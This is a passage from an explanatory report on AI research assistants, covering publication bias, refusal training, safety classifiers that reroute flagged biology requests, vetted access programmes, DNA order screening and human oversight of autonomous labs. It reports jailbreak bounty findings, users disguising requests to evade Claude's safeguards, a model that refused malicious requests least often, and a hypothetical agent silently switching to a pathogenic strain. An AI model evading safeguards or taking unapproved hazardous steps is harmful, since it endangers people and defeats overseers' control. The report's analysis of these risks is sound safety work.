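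Naser's audit offers indirect evidence on whether assistants' proposals resemble one another, which neither study measured. It compared the papers that different models cited, calculating overlap as the number of titles both models cited divided by the number either cited. For most pairs, the overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25. If two models cite equally many papers, an overlap of 0.2 means that a third of each model's titles also appear on the other's list. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer, the overlap was 0.54, or about 70% of each list. Some of this overlap probably comes from the prompts that supplied a list, and two systems can draw on the same papers and still produce different ideas. But the figures suggest that switching to a sibling model adds little variety.

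### Comparing assistants with people

Human researchers created these biases and still share them. A professor who is asked for the key papers on a topic will also name famous ones, and reviewers have favourite methods. Thelwall therefore warns against exaggerating the importance of bias in AI scores.

People also learn from failures that never reach a journal. Lee points out that experienced scientists hear about abandoned projects from mentors and colleagues, and have many failures of their own to draw on. A doctoral student might learn in a five-minute conversation that three groups have tried an idea and given up. An assistant that draws only on the published record has no access to this information unless someone writes it down.

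Another difference is uniformity. A panel of ten experts will have different preferences, some of which will cancel out. If a thousand laboratories use the same model, its biases affect all their work in the same direction. Thelwall adds that researchers who discover what a model favors may change their topics to suit it.

Assistants could also counteract some of these biases, because they can read across far more fields than any person. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists finding hidden connections between fields as a possible benefit of AI agents and convergent thinking as a danger, but it is a perspective article and measures neither. Developers can reward unusual ideas, as Kargupta and colleagues did with their Night Science system.

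Unpublished failures do the most damage when the ideas are unusual. If no paper combines two methods, perhaps nobody has thought of combining them, or perhaps several people tried and published nothing when it failed. An assistant that searches for gaps in the literature can't distinguish these cases, so it will sometimes present an approach that has already failed as a new opportunity. Its novelty check won't catch the error, because no paper on the combination exists.

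### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy for publication bias is to record failures where assistants can find them. *Dead Science Walking* proposes databases that list the hypothesis, method, effect size and margin of error for each null result. There is some evidence that models can learn from such records. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who trained language models on both failed and successful chemical reactions and found that this made their predictions of reaction outcomes more accurate.

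A database of failed experiments would need to separate those that failed because the hypothesis was wrong from those that failed because someone made a mistake. Lee suggests labelling each failure as a sound null result, a flawed experiment or an unclear case, but has not tested whether this helps. A larger obstacle is that scientists get little credit for publishing failures. The database would also lack the many past failures that nobody wrote up.

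When some failures are missing, a system can sometimes correct for them. In the example of the ineffective treatment, counting each null paper three times would give $5/(5+96)$, or about 5%, the true rate. This works only because the number of unpublished null results is known in the example. Real systems would have to estimate it, perhaps from registries that list studies before their results are known. Even without an estimate, an assistant can search specifically for failed replications and null results.

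Checking references for retractions is easier and should be routine, since public databases list tens of thousands of retracted papers. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that falls when a system uses retracted papers as support without a warning. An average score could hide the problem, though, because one retracted paper among 500 references would still give 0.998. The score would be more useful on topics with a history of fraud or dispute. It would not help with ego depletion, where the problem is a failed replication.

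Matching papers by field and date removes some of the bias in citation counts. In the matched pairs that Tong and colleagues used, a paper could not win just because it was older or came from a field with high citation rates, though it could still win because its topic was fashionable within that field. Thelwall's results suggest that finer matching may be necessary, because models favoured some topics over others even within a single journal.

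Using several models helps when their biases differ. In Naser's study, the check confirmed only 16.5% of references given by a single model, but 95.6% of those given by three or more. The prompts with supplied lists may have inflated the second figure, but agreement is probably still a useful sign that a paper exists. However, models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so filtering by agreement to catch fabrication could strengthen popularity bias. It might be better to accept references that several models give and look up the rest individually instead of discarding them. Varying the sources may help more than varying the models, for example by searching regional databases and trial registries as well as the usual academic search engines.

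Developers can also train models on measured outcomes instead of citations. Igoe and colleagues did this with an open model, using large genetic and drug-testing datasets that include null results as well as positive ones. They scored each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would give an average of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did no better, while the best trained version reached 0.177. But when the team trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept only 26% to 70% of its performance, depending on the area. It still gave sensible probabilities in the new area, but was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Each field would probably need its own record of successes and failures, which many fields have never kept.

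## Refusals, filters and vetted access

A developer's first chance to stop misuse comes when a request arrives, before the assistant has written a proposal or run any code. The developer can train the model to refuse, screen requests with a separate AI system, send some of them to a weaker model, or check who the user is. These measures work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, and are much less effective once people can download it.

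### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests and rewarding it for turning them down. Until 2025, this training was part of the baseline protection against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced stricter measures for Claude Opus 4, which the company adopted as a precaution before determining whether the model needed them.

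In trained refusal, the same model both judges the request and answers it, so a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety training (a jailbreak) removes the whole safeguard. Newer models are not always better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often. A general tendency to comply would explain both results.

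### Classifiers and rerouting

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so a prompt that defeats the model's training must also get past the classifier. In 2025 Anthropic aimed its classifiers at a small set of requests about weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company said it was trying to block only the most harmful misuses.

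By the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow filter was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the new models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. Anthropic therefore set the classifier to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. Other classifiers covered cyber security and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

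When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. Honest users still get a competent answer, but attackers get less help than Fable 5 could give.

In June, Opus 4.8 would probably have answered a patient asking about a blood test, a student asking how cells divide, and a virologist asking for help designing a vaccine. The treatment of biology questions has since changed. Anthropic said in August that it had expected its filter to frustrate such users, but that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

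In the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use material. The patient and the student would now usually get answers from Fable 5, but the virologist would still get them from Opus 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

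The revised filter also keeps a safety margin, though a narrower one than before. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to restricted topics.

Anthropic reported that the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it has described this figure in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks in its testing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right and the mix of questions was the same, the company later decided to let through at least 85 of every 100 biology requests that the launch filter rerouted. The September description doesn't support that conclusion, because the filter might still catch other kinds of request as often as before.

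Rerouting works only while the developer has a model that is weak enough to be safe and good enough to be useful. Opus 5.5, released in late September, scored 82.6% on a protein-design test when run without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted models Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 scored 79.1% and 85.1%. Rerouting a dangerous request to an unfiltered Opus 5.5 would therefore have done little to reduce the risk, and Anthropic gave that model the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5. As ordinary models improve, more of them will need filters, and a developer may have to reroute requests to older and older models.

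### Why most blocked requests are innocent

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows why even an accurate filter mostly blocks honest people. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, ten of them malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad 999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

The filter blocks about 10,000 innocent requests to stop nine or ten malicious ones. Only about one flagged request in a thousand is malicious, so a flag alone is very weak evidence against a user.

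Now suppose a revision cuts the wrongly flagged requests by 85%, from about 10,000 to 1,500, but also lowers the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 90%. The revision spares 8,500 honest requests and lets through, on average, half a malicious request more. That is 17,000 honest requests for each extra malicious one:

$$\frac{8{,}500}{0.5} = 17{,}000$$

The revision is worth making if answering one more malicious request does less harm than blocking 17,000 honest ones. That might be true when the request is for textbook chemistry, but probably not when the answer would supply the missing part of a workable weapon. Rerouting also changes the calculation, because an honest user loses less from a slightly worse answer than from no answer.

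Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this calculation with real figures, because the company's announcements don't include the share of malicious requests its biology filter catches or the share of innocent ones it flags. At launch, the company said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. That figure covers all users, including programmers who never ask about biology, so a toxicologist could still have run into the filter almost every day.

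### What researchers lose

Complaints began at launch. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* says some users reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that sessions had stopped mid-task.

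Interruptions are a bigger problem for a research assistant than for a chatbot, because one project can involve hundreds of requests to the model. If a filter wrongly flags each step of a 100-step project with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With a rate of 0.15%, the chance falls to about 14%. Real steps are not independent, since a microbiology project might set off the filter repeatedly while an astronomy project might never do so. Still, a rate that seems negligible for a single question can disrupt most long projects. A switch to a weaker model halfway through a project might also be hard to spot in the finished paper unless the harness records it.

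On at least one benchmark, safeguards so far appear to reduce performance across science as a whole only slightly. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work, while the same model with fewer restrictions scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

The loss is much larger in the restricted fields. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs, nearly 50% of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Scientists who have only Fable 5.1, including many of those best placed to develop new medicines, cannot use this ability.

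### Checking the user

Trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. It lets the developer judge the person as well as the wording of the request. It also makes careful checking practical, because a developer can spend several days vetting a laboratory that will send thousands of requests, even though it could not spend an hour on each of a million requests.

Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025. The company said at the time that staff vetted them by hand, checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is a more formal version. By September 2026 it had enrolled its first participants, who could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. Protections in other areas, such as cyber security,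 still applied.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for two versions of the company's current model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which keeps strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the programme, which the company says it has recently expanded. The invented virologist could get Mythos 5.2's help with a vaccine if Anthropic accepted her employer's application.

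OpenAI also vets institutions rather than relying on a user's own description. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to institutions that already have contracts with the company, selected partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit customers to the activities in their approved application, such as vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. Customers must also give formal assurances about their use. The company's separate *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives free access to its GPT-Rosalind model for defensive projects such as disease surveillance.

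In 2025, Google gave research organisations early access to its AI co-scientist, a multi-agent system that proposes hypotheses, through a trusted-tester programme. The programme was mainly a product test, so it is not closely comparable to a scheme that lifts biology restrictions for vetted users.

Vetting favours institutions that already have compliance staff and contracts. An independent scientist or a small laboratory may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove. Access can also depend on location. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Export controls had earlier cut off access to Mythos 5 until the government approved its return for a set of US organisations. An outbreak researcher at a non-US organisation might have had to use a weaker model, even with a strong case for access.

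Even after a respected institution is approved, an employee can misuse its access or someone can steal a password. To help detect such cases, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses objected to the company holding their data, so it is introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. That could work well against a rogue employee, but not if the institution's managers approve of the misuse.

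### Determined users

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that researchers tried to obscure the purpose of their work to avoid Claude's safeguards. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. In one case, a scientist reportedly wanted help drafting a grant proposal to genetically modify a virus.

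Anthropic noticed the activity and blocked it, which counts partly in favour of the safeguards, but nobody knows how many similar users the company missed. The case also exposes a weakness in identity checks. Anthropic received the requests through an intermediary, so it could not vet each scientist directly, and some of them might have passed a check that only required a real job at a real institution.

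Tests of the classifiers are mostly encouraging. In 2025 a reward scheme uncovered one universal jailbreak, a prompt that removes all of a system's safeguards. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000. A similar scheme for Fable 5's cyber security classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before they are widely used.

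There is less public evidence on biology. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it gave outside organisations a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers. The critique concerns the company's judgment of how dangerous the model is, which determines how strict the filters need to be.

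If a filter misses 5% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is rarely enough for a whole project, though, and a developer that tracks flagged requests by account can ban the user long before the 20th attempt. A filter is therefore much more useful when someone follows up on its flags.

Risks are harder to track in an AI research assistant because its harness divides the work into steps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared research systems on 240 hazardous tasks from six fields. Systems without dedicated safety layers, including versions of Sakana AI's system and Google's co-scientist, refused between 0% and 22% of the tasks. SafeScientist, an earlier system with four separate filters, refused 85% to 90%. But its filters don't pass on their results, so the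 part that runs experiments gets no warning from the planning stage.

The team's own system keeps one running risk level for the whole project. Any stage can raise it, and certain combinations of warnings raise it further. Before each tool call, the system also checks the proposed action against all the agent's earlier actions. It refused 92% to 95% of the hazardous tasks and caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that SafeScientist's step-by-step monitor had missed. When the team tested the two additions separately on one model, sharing the risk level across stages raised refusals only from 87% to 89.5%. Checking sequences raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%, so most of the gain in tool safety came from checking the agent's actions together.

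These refusal rates don't show how often the models refuse harmless requests. Every task in the set was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%. The models also dated from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often on their own.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections disappear when a developer releases an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately using the published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on.

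An early example is CycleResearcher, a set of models for writing machine-learning papers. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained versions with 12 billion to 123 billion parameters, along with a second model to review the papers. They released the code, data and model weights, with a warning at the top of their paper that they were "not advocating the use of LLMs for paper writing".

The potential for fraud was unusually clear. To save time, the team had the models invent experimental results during training instead of running experiments. The reviewing model scored each paper, and further training favoured the versions with higher scores. The finished papers averaged 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human-written preprints. The team disclosed that the results were fabricated, but a dishonest user could leave that out.

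The team tried to discourage misuse with watermarks, which are hidden patterns that help identify AI-written text, and a licence that required users to declare their use of the models. Both measures are reasonable, and the licence at least makes the developers' expectations clear to honest users. But to enforce it, the team would have to learn that someone had broken it, identify that person and take legal action, possibly in another country. The team cannot see what people type into their own copies of the models, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the licence.

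A watermark helps only if the text reaches someone who checks for it. That could happen with a fake paper sent to a journal, but not with a harmful plan that its user keeps private. Developers also can't take back a release. Anthropic changed its biology filter for every Fable 5 user in August, but Weng and colleagues could not have added a new safeguard to copies already downloaded.

Open models have advantages for research. Scientists can inspect them, repeat each other's experiments and keep sensitive data on their own computers, and no company can cut off their access because of where they live. For a system limited to machine-learning papers, these benefits may well outweigh the risk of fraud. The balance is different for a model that could substantially help with a weapon, and that judgment has to be made before release because nobody can reverse an open release.

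### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Carrying out a biological plan written with an open model still requires physical materials. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA online, so the supplier may be able to catch misuse that the AI developer could not. To screen an order, the supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask for more information or refuse to make the DNA.

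In June 2026, leading technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders of synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, their open letter warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. If knowledge becomes easier to get, controlling materials becomes more important. Mandatory screening would also stop customers refused by one supplier from going to another that doesn't screen. The rules would fall mainly on an industry other than the signatories' own, though this doesn't invalidate their argument.

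US research policy also leaves a gap before the laboratory stage. A policy released the month after the letter bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. It covers plans to create such an agent from a computer design. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. If a project stays on a computer until its designer orders DNA, that order may be the first thing an outsider can examine.

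DNA screening has an advantage over a chatbot's filter because the supplier sees exactly what the customer wants made, however innocently the customer described it to an AI system. Suppliers also handle far fewer orders than AI companies handle messages, so trained staff can investigate a larger share of the suspicious ones. But vaccine laboratories have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, so suppliers, like AI companies, have difficulty judging a customer's purpose. Screening also compares orders with known threats, which is less reliable for new designs, and it doesn't address chemical weapons, cyber attacks or fake papers.

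Screening adds the most protection when it catches the cases that the AI developer's safeguards miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 5% of malicious projects and DNA screening misses 20%. If the failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But a professional with a respected employer and a plausible explanation could pass both checks for the same reason, so the true figure might be close to 5%. The record-keeping that the letter requested could help identify such people, because investigators could compare a customer's orders over time, even if each had looked legitimate when the supplier approved it.

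## What human oversight requires

Human oversight means supervision by people who understand what a system is doing and have the power and time to stop or change it. Developers usually offer it as the safeguard for the middle of a project. A classifier can stop a project at the first request, and a DNA supplier may check an order near the end, but an assistant can take thousands of steps in between that neither check covers.

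An overseer needs competence, information, authority and time. They must know the field well enough to recognise a dangerous or mistaken step, and they must see what the system actually did, not only its own summary. They must also be able to stop the work when colleagues want it to continue, and have enough time to review each step before it takes effect. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. A professor with 400 approval requests a day has no time to apply her expertise, and a biosafety officer who first learns of an experiment from the finished paper cannot stop it.

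### One project under three kinds of oversight

In a hypothetical project, a plant scientist asks an AI assistant for a way to help wheat survive drought. The assistant proposes altering a harmless soil bacterium so that it lives longer in dry ground. It writes code to compare possible changes, then sends instructions to a robotic laboratory. After several failed rounds, it replaces the bacterium with a close relative that survives drying much better but sometimes infects hospital patients. Because the assistant judges bacteria by how well they survive in dry soil, it treats the switch as a routine improvement.

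With step-by-step approval, a person must agree to each action before it happens. The scientist would get a request to change the strain, and if she recognised the name she could refuse before anyone had made anything dangerous. But the request might read "replace strain 14 with strain 22" and arrive between requests to rerun a script and adjust a temperature.

Under supervision, the system works by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Before the project began, the scientist could give the harness a list of permitted organisms and have it pause whenever the assistant tried to use another, so she would catch the switch without reading hundreds of other steps. This works only if someone realises in advance that the choice of organism matters. For example, limits on spending and temperature alone would not alert her to the switch.

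In after-the-fact review, a person reads the logs and results once the work is done. This is often enough for a literature search or a piece of isolated code, because the reviewer can discard a bad plan that exists only on a computer. In laboratory work, an altered bacterium might already exist by the time of the review. The reviewer could have it destroyed but could not undo any infection it had already caused.

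The best choice therefore changes as the project moves towards the laboratory. The scientist might review the proposal and code after the assistant has finished them, personally approve the organism, the DNA order and the first laboratory run, and then let repeated runs proceed under supervision. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) make similar distinctions. They use "human-in-the-loop" for intervention in every decision, "human-on-the-loop" for intervention during design plus monitoring, and "human-in-command" for oversight that includes deciding whether to use the system at all. In the example, that decision would be whether to connect the assistant to a laboratory.

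Late review corrected the record on the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) describes how the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the work and found that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* later published a correction. The two chemists had the competence to check the work and, once the paper was out, the information they needed, but they had no authority over the laboratory. A late correction was tolerable because the dispute was about whether the materials were new, not whether they were safe to make.

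### Putting safeguards before autonomy

In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, the preprint of their risk classification, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should control the risks of scientific agents before giving the agents more autonomy. They point out that agents become harder to monitor as their abilities approach or exceed those of the people overseeing them. They judged that by 2024 agents had already surpassed most non-experts in chemical design. Safety tests had not kept up, because existing science benchmarks mainly checked whether a model refused malicious requests, which can't reveal whether an agent will release a toxic gas during a legitimate task.

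Their proposal has three parts, covering people, the agent itself and the agent's actions.

Human oversight would include regulating the people who use and develop these systems. Users would have to complete training and pass a test to receive a licence. The system would record every session under the user's licence number, and auditors would review the records and could revoke the licence. Before starting a project, researchers would submit its aims and risks to a committee, much as they do for clinical studies. Developers would face independent checks at several stages and would have to keep detailed logs of their own decisions.

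To align the agent, developers would include hazardous scientific requests in the training data and reward the model for handling them safely. Testers would also attack the finished agent to find its weaknesses. Tang and colleagues noted that nobody was yet doing this specifically for scientific agents.

**Regulating actions and feedback.** Developers would restrict which tools the agent can use, for example by letting it read files but not change them. A committee of experts would have to approve each use of a critical tool. The agent would practice in a simulated laboratory, where it could safely learn that a careless step causes contamination. It would also train on the results of real laboratory actions, marked by experts, and a second model, the "critic," would check its output.

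In the wheat project, the tool committee would be the most useful of these measures, because its members would see the name of the new strain before the robot handled it. The simulation might not help, since a simulator built to detect spills would treat both strains alike.

Tang and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the framework or estimate its cost. Licences depend on someone controlling access, so they would do little to restrict open-weight models that people run privately. The framework would improve the overseers' competence, information and authority, but it would also take up much of their time. If a committee had to approve every use of a critical tool, it could delay the laboratory's work more than any other step.

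Whether safeguards need to come first depends on what happens if they come late. If an agent damages a dataset, its developers can restore a copy and then add the missing restriction, but if it makes something infectious, adding the restriction afterward may be too late. The case for putting safeguards first is therefore much stronger for agents that control laboratory equipment than for those that only write proposals, at least while someone checks each proposal before acting on it.

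### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to constant approval is that people can't keep it up. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, in which an AI-driven system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. It cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. If one person had approved each test, working eight hours a day for 60 days without a break, the time available per test would have been

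$$\frac{60 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{36{,}000} = 48 \text{ seconds}$$

Nobody could judge experiments properly at that rate for two months. It would make more sense to approve similar mixtures in batches, provided that one safety judgement covers every mixture in a batch.

People who review requests repeatedly also learn to stop looking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. An overseer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months without any sign that something is wrong. A colleague who reads each request carefully would be slower and would seem to achieve nothing extra until a dangerous one arrived.

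Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Da Silva and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overtrusted machine recommendations when human judgement might have been better. They also draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work leaves people to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the practice they need to handle those failures.

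This opinion article gives no experimental figures on how often laboratory overseers miss a dangerous step. The overconfident novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because they were answering questions themselves, not supervising an agent. Surveys suggest that scientists are wary. According to figures from the publisher Wiley cited by da Silva and colleagues, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about false output rose from 51% to 64%. But someone who worries about AI in general may still approve a request without checking it carefully, especially after reviewing hundreds that day.

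Some scientists would go further and take people out of most steps. One interviewed by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, cites the safety record of driverless cars and suggests that people should set the goals without always controlling the steps. Machines don't get tired, and automation could remove many human errors. But driverless cars have a long record of measured crashes on known roads, and automated biology has no comparable record yet. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biological experiments. In the wheat project, the danger came from the steps toward the goal, though the goal itself was fine.

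Both sides have a point, and they conflict less if people approve only the few decisions that could cause serious or irreversible harm. The main difficulty is identifying those decisions in advance, especially when an agent can change its plan.

### AutoDNA, a laboratory run by agents

AutoDNA, the automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a difficult case because its developers designed it to work without step-by-step supervision. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the preprint version worked. One agent plans the requested experiment, helped by others that search the literature, suggest improvements and check which chemicals are in stock. Another agent writes code for the instruments, and a sixth runs it, checks the results and reports back to the planner. If the results fall short,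 the planner tries again.

The agents handled some problems well. When two experiments needed the same heater, they rewrote one program to use a different instrument that could hold the same temperature. In another test, they found that the code never moved a liquid into place and added the missing step. They also chose on their own which conditions to vary when improving a method. That makes the system more useful, but it means an overseer can't simply approve a list of options at the start.

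The longest demonstration stored a one-sentence quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. In the preprint, this took 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments over 162.9 hours. Approving each step was not realistic, because the system performed one every 63 seconds on average, day and night. The version that *Nature* published on November 4, 2026 took 11,382 operations, according to a Chinese news report by 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*.

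Wu and colleagues wrote that the preprint run needed no manual intervention except restocking chemicals. For the system as a whole, people also handled setup, kept it running and interpreted some of the results, as Turner notes from the methods section of the *Nature* paper. Not all of this work counts as oversight, since someone in the room to restock chemicals may know nothing about the experiment and have no authority to stop it.

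In comments to *Nature* that Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA had enough oversight, objecting that once people have set up the operation, they are no longer in the loop and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of the system's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen's answer accepts much of the criticism, because those measures would let a person intervene.

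AutoDNA automatically checks its instrument code by running it in a simulation first, which could catch an attempt to measure a sample before loading it. But James Zou, in a commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper, distinguishes this kind of operational safety from biosecurity. A robot can carry out a dangerous experiment without error. None of the six agents in the preprint decides whether an experiment should happen. The agent that manages chemicals rejects a plan if something is out of stock, but it doesn't reject plans for being hazardous.

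The present danger seems small, because the demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals, and the strands that stored the quotation were eight letters long, far shorter than a typical gene. But Wu and colleagues want to extend the platform to more exploratory research and to more users without expertise. Those users can't competently oversee their own experiments, so someone at the laboratory would have to. Turner recommends screening each experiment before it runs, controlling who has access and recording who authorised the work. A laboratory that makes its own DNA would also need to screen the sequences itself, since no outside supplier would do so.

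### The responsibility gap

Suppose the altered bacterium in the wheat project infects a technician. Punishing the assistant that chose the strain would achieve nothing, because it is software. The scientist who started the project may not have been trained to supervise such a system, and she had no realistic way to follow its decisions. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026), an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, calls this a responsibility gap, in which nobody bears full responsibility for an error because everyone involved has some excuse.

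Hosseini and colleagues compare researchers who rely too much on agents to drivers who fall asleep at the wheel with driving assistance on. They worry that the problem will grow as scientists lose skills. Guidelines tell researchers to check what AI produces, but people who have never done a task by hand may not be able to check it. Today's senior scientists learned the work before agents arrived, but their successors may not learn it at all. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects remain largely unknown. They suggest keeping some entry-level work in human hands so trainees can learn from it, even if a machine would be faster.

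They propose that research teams include an "AI guarantor", a named person who takes responsibility for the AI-assisted work. They also want institutions to teach researchers how to find errors and biases in AI output.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) put responsibility more firmly on the scientist. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. Similarly, they argue, scientists who set an agent to work take on a duty to oversee it. Resnik and colleagues admit that researchers might not know every decision an autonomous agent has made. They want people to be substantially involved early on and at crucial decision points, rather than only approving a finished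 paper.

The comparison with a parent is helpful, but it makes the overseer's job look easier than it is. A parent can see a child reaching for a plate, but the person responsible for AutoDNA would face a new action every minute, and most of these actions would be meaningless without the rest of the plan. Naming a guarantor settles who must answer for a mistake, but it prevents the mistake only if the guarantor can see the work, understand it and stop it in time.

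### What European rules require

The Commission's guidelines agree with Resnik and colleagues that researchers remain ultimately responsible for scientific output. Researchers should check every reference an AI system gives them, along with its summary of the source, because the system can cite a real paper but describe it wrongly. Research organisations should train staff to verify output, track how people use AI and guard against possible misuse. Where necessary, they should run AI tools that they govern themselves, which would also make it easier to keep logs and control access.

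These guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission encourages institutions to adapt them. They focus more on research integrity than on weapons or automated laboratories. They also state that intervening in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A university that followed them would have a clear statement of who is responsible, but would still have to decide which steps in the wheat project need approval.

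The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains binding duties on oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover almost everything an overseer needs, although neither article explicitly mentions time.

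These two articles probably cover few AI research assistants. The Act's high-risk category includes uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products, but not scientific research in general. Article 2 also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A European university that built its own AutoDNA purely for research would probably qualify for this exemption. A commercial chatbot would not, because people use it for many other purposes, but helping with a research proposal would not normally make it high-risk. Separate rules require the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but not the laboratories that use them, to assess and reduce serious risks.

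The high-risk duties were originally due to apply mostly from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others.

### The American policy and work done on a computer

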